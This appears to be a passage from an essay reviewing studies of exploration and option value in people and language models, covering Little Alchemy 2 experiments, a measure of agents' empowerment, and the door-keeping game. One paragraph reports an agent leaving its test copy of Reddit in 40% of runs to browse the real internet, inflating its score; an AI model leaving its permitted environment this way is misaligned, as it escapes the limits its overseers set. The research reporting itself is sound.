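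Lampinen and colleagues' first experiment mostly tested whether agents could use the results of their own experiments, since the expert's fixed sequence set when they did each one. ARC-AGI-3 also tests whether players can choose their own experiments. But anyone who starts a game without instructions has an obvious reason to explore. Missing evidence may be harder to notice when a task looks familiar, as with the machine that wiped the whole painting.

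### Combining elements

In the game *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements in pairs to discover new ones, such as steam. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, so players who try pairs at random soon make little progress.

*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle et al., 2023) uses the game to study how people explore, with data from 29,493 players and about 4.7 million attempted combinations. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tests language models on the same game and compares them with these players.

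Both studies distinguish two reasons for choosing an element. A player might choose it because they have rarely used it and are uncertain about what it does. Pan and colleagues score this as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{t+1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts so far and $t$ is how often the player has used the element. After 100 attempts, an unused element scores about 2.1 and one used nine times scores about 0.7.

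A player might instead choose an element because it is likely to lead to many others. The studies call this empowerment, although that term usually refers to channel capacity, which is a different quantity. "Human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. If an element's value is the number of new elements it leads to, a combination with a 10% chance of producing "human" has a value of 8.3, while one that is certain to produce "alien" has a value of 1. Brändle and colleagues estimated the chances with a neural network. Their analysis indicated that people's choices depended on both empowerment and uncertainty.

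Pan and colleagues gave each model 500 attempts. These are the average numbers of elements discovered:

| Player | Elements |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

The comparison is unfair to the people, because 90% of them stopped before reaching 500 attempts. They would probably have found more elements if they had continued.

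The Llama models and GPT-4o mostly chose elements they had rarely used, and gave almost no weight to where an element might lead. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, gave this more weight than people did. With more randomness in their choices, the other models repeated themselves less, but most of their new combinations failed. Explicit strategy advice raised GPT-4o's average to 43, but the increase was not statistically significant.

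Pan and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the larger Llama model, which processes its input in a series of layers. Information about the eventual choice was clearest in the first layer, information about uncertainty in the second, and information about empowerment in the 72nd. They suggest that the model in effect settles on a choice before it has computed where the choice could lead. When they switched off the feature most closely linked to empowerment, empowerment influenced the model's choices even less. This shows that the feature affected those choices, but the researchers say the cause remains unclear.

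These models are now old, so we can't use their scores to judge how well current systems explore. But the contrast between o1 and GPT-4o suggests that training a model to reason can improve exploration. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, found about as many elements as people did. However, the study can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of more time to reason. The training data may also have included lists of the game's recipes, which would let models find elements without exploring.

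The results are also weak evidence about whether players value options for their own sake. The game's aim is to find as many elements as possible, so anyone who wants to win should prefer elements that lead to many others. The studies' measure of empowerment also rises with the chance that a combination will work immediately, which would attract even a player who never looked ahead. And combining elements doesn't use them up, so players can gain options but never have to protect them.

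### Measuring the control that agents have

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured how much control language models have over their surroundings when using websites and software tools. They wanted a way to assess an agent's abilities without writing a separate test for each goal.

They estimate how much an agent's present action reveals about the state of its environment some steps later, averaged over the situations the agent reaches. Unlike the 2005 definition of empowerment, this estimate depends on how the agent behaves. An agent that always took the same action in a given situation would score zero, however many alternatives it had.

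In two simple text games, estimates of agents' control agreed well with exact calculations, and agents with more control tended to earn more reward. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced one model's control from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a game about moving around a grid. On three of the four groups of websites tested, the correlation between control and reward across models was between 0.83 and 0.94. The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

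Some agents had high empowerment scores for bad reasons. One model left the test's copy of Reddit in 40% of its runs and browsed the real internet, which raised its score without helping it complete its tasks. In a customer service test, smaller models made many invalid requests and so received many different error messages. The measure counted this variety as control, so the weakest models scored highest. Both cases reflect a general problem with empowerment, which does not take into account whether outcomes matter.

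A test by Song and colleagues bears more directly on whether agents gain options. They set up a website where the agent had to find a username and password before it could use the administrator's pages. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated mutual information averaged 0.268 bits when the agent entered valid login details and −0.094 bits when it entered invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects errors in the estimate.

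Logging in gave the agent many new effective options, and the measure detected this even though nobody had specified that passwords were important. But the agent needed to log in to do its assigned task, so the result shows only that it could gain access when this was useful. It doesn't show that the agent wanted access for later or would have given anything up to keep it. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that more options aren't always better, since one good job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

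### Paying to keep options open

The evidence about this is clearer in people. In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely had people play a computer game with several doors. Players had a limited number of clicks and could earn money by clicking inside the room behind a door. In one version, a door shrank whenever the player clicked elsewhere and eventually disappeared unless the player went back to it. People in this version used more of their clicks to switch between doors, and gave up earnings to keep doors they had little reason to use.

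For example, suppose a player knows that one room pays an average of 3 cents per click and another pays 2. If she uses one click in ten just to keep the worse room's door open, she gives up about 30 cents over 100 clicks. The option she keeps is worth nothing by the formula for option value, because nothing she could learn would make her choose that room.

A player who didn't know what the rooms paid would have good reason to keep several doors open, since a neglected room might be better. But Shin and Ariely found that people kept protecting doors even when they had information about the payoffs and more experience of the game. A final experiment suggested that they were avoiding the feeling of loss rather than trying to stay flexible. So at least some of this behaviour seems to come from a drive rather than a calculation about the future. Like the tax on commitment, this drive can make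 people give up too much to keep an option.

Dean and McNeill's experiment with work contracts suggested that people can also want flexibility because they are unsure what they will want later. Together, the two studies suggest that people keep options open partly because they expect to learn something and partly because they dislike losing options. Since people are generally intelligent and still keep options open when doing so leaves them worse off, general intelligence can't require getting the balance exactly right.

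The AI experiments in this section hardly test whether systems protect their options. In ARC-AGI-3, some games let the player undo a move, and people in the foundation's tests could restart a level at any time. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that counting actions also takes account of risk, because a player that takes fewer actions meets fewer dangers. But after a mistake that forces a restart, the player only has to make some extra moves. A player that recklessly tries everything in the first few moves and then restarts can still score well, although this would be disastrous with an irreplaceable painting. Mentee did face permanent traps, but its mentor already knew where they were.

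A better test could copy the council's decision about the valley. Researchers could let an agent choose between acting now, which would permanently rule out the alternative, and giving up a small reward to wait. Useful news would arrive during the wait in only some runs. An agent that understood option value would wait only when it expected useful news. One that always waited would have a drive to keep options open, as the people in the door game seem to have had, and one that never waited would lack the ability to recognize when waiting is worthwhile.
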